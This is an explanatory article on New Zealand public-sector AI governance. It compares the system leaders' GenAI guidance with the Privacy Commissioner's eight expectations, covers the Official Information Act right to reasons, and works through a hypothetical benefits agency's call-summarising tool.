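In their white paper *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (16 March 2026), Bocacao, Knott and Lensen argue that the existing law is mostly sound but agencies lack one usable set of instructions for following it. They want a single New Zealand AI manual. The paper also includes the criticism about Te Tiriti. The GCDO published the Framework and the GenAI guidance together, but organised the guidance around the OECD's principles instead of the Framework's five. The guidance also overlaps with the Algorithm Charter, an older voluntary commitment overseen by Stats NZ, and each omits useful material that the other contains. The Charter has a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact, but no agency has published a completed assessment, according to Bocacao and colleagues.

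The most important legal argument in *Rules and best practice in NZ for algorithm and AI system delivery* concerns the Official Information Act (OIA). Section 23 gives people a right to the reasons for a decision that affects them personally. The chapter explains that an agency must state its findings on the important facts, where those findings came from and how they led to the conclusion. An approximate explanation, or one made up afterwards, is not enough. An agency would therefore breach the OIA if it let a system make such a decision and could not accurately explain how the system reached it. Under the GenAI guidance, agencies should be able to explain their decisions, but the guidance does not mention this right.

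The argument is strong when AI makes the decision alone, but less clear when a person makes the final decision, as the guidance advises. If an official reads the file, weighs the facts and uses GenAI only to word the letter, the reasons are the official's own. But if the official accepts a GenAI recommendation after a quick read, any reasons written later may not be the real ones. This problem is not unique to AI, since people also justify their own decisions after the fact. Still, the way participants at MBIE accepted first drafts suggests that a human signature alone is weak evidence that a human did the reasoning.

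The GCDO has not publicly answered the white paper. Bocacao and colleagues say the office "was unavailable for comment when contacted". The policy template, issued the same month, addresses several of their complaints. It follows the Framework's five principles, lists the OIA and the Human Rights Act among the relevant laws, and refers to the Treaty.

The template also advises against giving AI a significant role in decisions that might harm an individual, such as "responding to requests or complaints". An agency that followed this strictly would have less trouble giving reasons under section 23. It would also have to limit its use of GenAI to answer OIA requests, which the 2025 guidance lists as an opportunity, and to reply to complaints sent to ministers, which MBIE classed as difficult letters in its trial.

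## What the Privacy Commissioner expects

The Privacy Commissioner published expectations for generative AI two months before the system leaders issued their advice, and wrote them for a much wider audience. The Commissioner oversees compliance with the Privacy Act 2020, which covers businesses and community groups as well as government bodies. The Act's term for all of them is "agencies". A company that answers phones for a ministry, for example, has to comply with the Act even though the system leaders' advice was not written for it.

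### Guidance, law and enforcement

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner is a state body but is independent of ministers. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2023), it investigates complaints free from their influence, including complaints about ministers or their departments.

The information privacy principles at the core of the Act govern how agencies collect, store, use and share information about identifiable people. The Commissioner's expectations are guidance rather than law, so an agency can fall short of one without breaching any of these principles. For example, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Periodic Update Report on Developments in Data Protection Law in New Zealand* (2025) notes that the Act requires a PIA for one kind of formal information-sharing agreement. The expectations ask for a PIA before any use of a generative tool. An agency that skipped it might not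 have broken the law, but would find it harder to show that it had taken the reasonable steps to check accuracy that the Act requires.

Anyone who thinks an agency has breached their privacy can complain to the Commissioner for free. If the Commissioner's office investigates, it works out which principles the agency may have breached, hears from both sides and forms a view, usually within six months. This view does not normally bind the agency, but the office can make enforceable rulings on complaints about people's access to their own information. Unresolved cases can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, and from there to the courts.

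The Commissioner can also issue a compliance notice, which orders an agency to start or stop doing something. The first two went to public bodies, the Reserve Bank in September 2021 and the Police that December. The Police notice required them to delete photographs and duplicate prints of young people.

### From a letter to eight expectations

In March 2023, MBIE blocked its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, according to RNZ's *Government ministry blocks AI technology from staff use* (2023). No government-wide rules existed yet. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that the Commissioner, Michael Webster, was publicly calling for regulators to work out a response together and asked who would make sure that ChatGPT respected Māori culture.

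On 3 May, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner told the justice minister in its *Quarterly Report of the Privacy Commissioner* (2023) that Webster was writing to key public sector chief executives. He wanted them to form a group of digital regulators, as Australia had done. His letter is probably the one that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2023) mentioned on 25 May, which cautioned government agencies against "prematurely jumping into" generative AI without a proper assessment.

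In the 25 May announcement, Webster also set out seven expectations. He revised them on 15 June and made engagement with Māori, previously part of the privacy impact assessment, an eighth expectation.

The June text, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is also firmer about openness. In May, Webster had asked agencies to be "clear and upfront" with clients. In June he said that agencies must tell clients, before collecting their information, how, when and why they use any tool likely to affect them. He became more cautious about human review. The May announcement said that such review "will mitigate" the risk of acting on inaccurate information, but the June text says only that it "can help".

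Webster told RNZ that agencies should each decide whether to use AI, but that he expected them not to go ahead if the risks were too high.

### The principles behind the expectations

In September 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles* extended the advice to all AI tools and explained how the Act's 13 principles apply to them. The expectations match the principles roughly as follows:

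| Expectation | Main principles it serves |
|---|---|
| 1. Senior leaders consider the risks and approve the tool | None in particular |
| 2. The tool is necessary and proportionate | 1 (collect only what a lawful purpose requires) |
| 3. The agency completes a PIA first | All |
| 4. The agency tells people about the tool | 3 (openness about collection), 4 (fair collection) |
| 5. The agency engages with Māori | 8 (accuracy) |
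| 6. The agency has procedures for accuracy and access | 6 (access), 7 (correction), 8 (accuracy) |
| 7. A person reviews outputs before the agency acts | 8 (accuracy) |
| 8. The provider does not retain or disclose inputs | 5 (security), 10 (use), 11 (disclosure), 12 (overseas disclosure) |

The match is loosest for the second expectation, which concerns the need for the tool, while principle 1 concerns the need for the information.

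Much of what the Commissioner expects follows from principle 8, which requires an agency to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information is accurate, complete and not misleading before using or disclosing it. Under the September guidance, false statements about a person count as personal information. If a chatbot's output wrongly states that a client owes a debt and an official copies it into the client's file, the agency has collected personal information about that client and is responsible for checking it.

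The guidance also warns that having a "human in the loop" may not satisfy principle 8, because people who oversee automated systems often fail to notice errors, so it asks agencies to give reviewers enough authority and resources. MBIE's Copilot trial suggests the warning was sound.

Personal information is harder to access and correct once it has gone into a model. An agency can find and correct a letter in a client's file, but if a company has trained a model on the letter, there may be no practical way to find or correct that information in the model. The Commissioner strongly cautions against using sensitive or confidential data for training.

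### Why it matters what the provider keeps

Under the eighth expectation, agencies should not enter personal or confidential information unless they have explicit confirmation that the provider neither retains nor discloses it. Alternatively, they can remove anything that would make a person identifiable.

The legal position depends largely on whether the provider uses the information for its own purposes. For example, an agency might send a client's letter to an American company's tool for a summary. If the company only processes the letter for the agency, this is not an overseas disclosure under principle 12, but the agency remains responsible for protecting the letter. If the company also trains a model on the letter, the agency may have disclosed it overseas, which principle 12 allows only under certain conditions.

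The agency may also breach principles 10 and 11, which generally limit the use and disclosure of information to the purpose for which the agency collected it, or a directly related one. For example, a client who writes to arrange repayment of a debt is supplying information for that purpose, not to improve a chatbot.

Retention alone is less serious. A cloud company might store the letter only on the agency's behalf, which principle 12 does not treat as disclosure, though the agency then has another copy to protect. Read literally, the eighth expectation rules this out too, so it is stricter than the Act. The September guidance is more flexible and suggests that agencies prefer tools they can run offline or contracts that stop the provider from training on inputs. But on its summary page, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2023) recommends not using AI tools for personal information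 "if in doubt".

### How the two sets of guidance differ

The Commissioner and the system leaders both ask for senior approval, a privacy impact assessment, openness and human review. They differ most on personal information. In 2023 the leaders ruled out entering it into any tool outside the agency's environment, whatever the provider promised. The Commissioner would allow it in an outside tool if the agency had confirmed that the provider would not retain or disclose it.

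The leaders were also stricter about internal tools, but the difference narrowed when the GCDO relaxed the conditions for these tools in 2025. An agency using an enterprise tool should still get the provider to confirm what information it keeps, because buying an enterprise product does not by itself determine this.

The Commissioner asks for more in other respects. The eighth expectation covers all confidential information, such as a company's prices, whereas the leaders' firm rule on external tools covered only personal information and material classified SENSITIVE or above. The Commissioner also wants the PIA to include feedback from the communities the tool affects.

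The leaders wanted a PIA for "any testing or use", which includes pilots. They also asked agencies to send copies of their PIAs and AI policies to the GCPO, which is not among the Commissioner's expectations. It is unclear how many agencies complied. In February 2024 the GCPO's office was preparing to answer an OIA request about which agencies had shared an AI policy. The office said it intended to name Land Information New Zealand, which had sent its policy that January, in emails the agency later released (LINZ, 2024). The emails do not show whether other agencies had sent theirs.

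### A tool that summarises client calls

Suppose a benefits agency wants an enterprise tool to record phone calls with clients and write a summary for each client's file. It could meet the eight expectations like this:

1. Senior leaders approve the tool after considering what a bad summary could do. For example, a wrong date for the end of a job could delay someone's payments.
2. The agency asks whether it needs the tool. If staff already write good notes in two minutes, recording every call may be disproportionate.
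3. The agency completes a PIA before it tests the tool on real calls. The PIA traces the audio from the phone to the provider and then to the client's file, and the agency asks clients what they think of the plan.
4. A message tells callers about the tool before they give any information. The September guidance suggests that phone lines consider offering an opt-out, which is especially important here because clients cannot take their claim to another agency.
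5. The agency works with Māori to identify risks and checks that the tool can handle te reo Māori. The Commissioner has heard concerns that systems from overseas do not work accurately for Māori.
6. Clients can ask for their summaries and request corrections. The agency may need the recording to settle a dispute about what someone said, but the longer it keeps recordings, the more a hacker could steal.
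7. The staff member who took the call corrects the summary before saving it. The agency has to allow time for this, or staff with another caller waiting will approve whatever the tool wrote.
8. The agency gets explicit confirmation, preferably in the contract, that the provider will not retain or disclose the calls. If the provider insists on using them to improve its speech recognition, the agency should choose another tool.

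### Principle 3A and people who are not on the call

Callers also talk about other people. If a caller mentions that her sister has moved in and pays rent, the agency has collected the sister's personal information indirectly. Since 1 May 2026, principle 3A has required agencies to take reasonable steps to make the person concerned aware of indirect collection, unless an exception applies.

When a client talks about her sister, staff taking notes would probably write down only what mattered to the claim, while a recording includes every relative, neighbour and employer she mentions. The agency could set the tool to leave irrelevant people out of its summaries, but they would still be in the recording.

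Principle 3A may also apply to chatbot use. Under the September 2023 guidance, asking an AI system a question counts as collection if the system generates information about a person, even if the answer is false. An official who asks a chatbot about a named job applicant may therefore be collecting information indirectly. The GCDO published the GenAI guidance before Parliament added principle 3A, so agencies need to consult the Commissioner's separate guidance on that principle.

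### AI and the Commissioner in 2025 and 2026

Webster's Biometric Processing Privacy Code sets binding rules for biometric technologies such as facial recognition. It took effect for new users in November 2025 and for existing users in August 2026. The code limits the use of biometrics to predict people's emotions. If the benefits agency's tool also judged from callers' voices whether they were angry, the agency might have to comply with it.

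The Commissioner has relied on the Act and the 2023 guidance for generative AI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *New guidance gives agencies’ confidence about how Privacy Act works* (November 2026) listed guidance from the past year on children's wellbeing, education, biometrics and principle 3A, but none specifically about AI.

In July 2026, Webster said that protecting privacy as AI spreads must go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data, according to Tukaki (2026) in *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*.

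One lesson from the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry into a breach at the health portal Manage My Health applies to the client calls, although the inquiry did not concern AI. He said in his office's *Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies* (2026) that agencies relying on people's authorisation must explain clearly and precisely what those people are agreeing to. If the benefits agency relied on callers' agreement, a recorded message that it "may use digital tools to improve our service" would probably not be enough.

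On 25 November 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game*, Webster said that AI was "really upping the stakes" and that agencies often considered privacy only after buying technology. He said they could adopt AI with governance that ensures sensitive personal information "does not leave their database". Taken literally, this is stricter than the eighth expectation and closer to the system leaders' 2023 rule on external tools. But he said it in a press release and did not present it as a change to the expectations.

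Webster also said that compliance with the Act "remains too low" and called for a stronger Act. In a 2026 survey by his office, 73% of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious privacy breaches and 70% supported a power to audit organisations. He had already asked for a tougher penalty regime in 2023, the year he published his expectations for generative AI.
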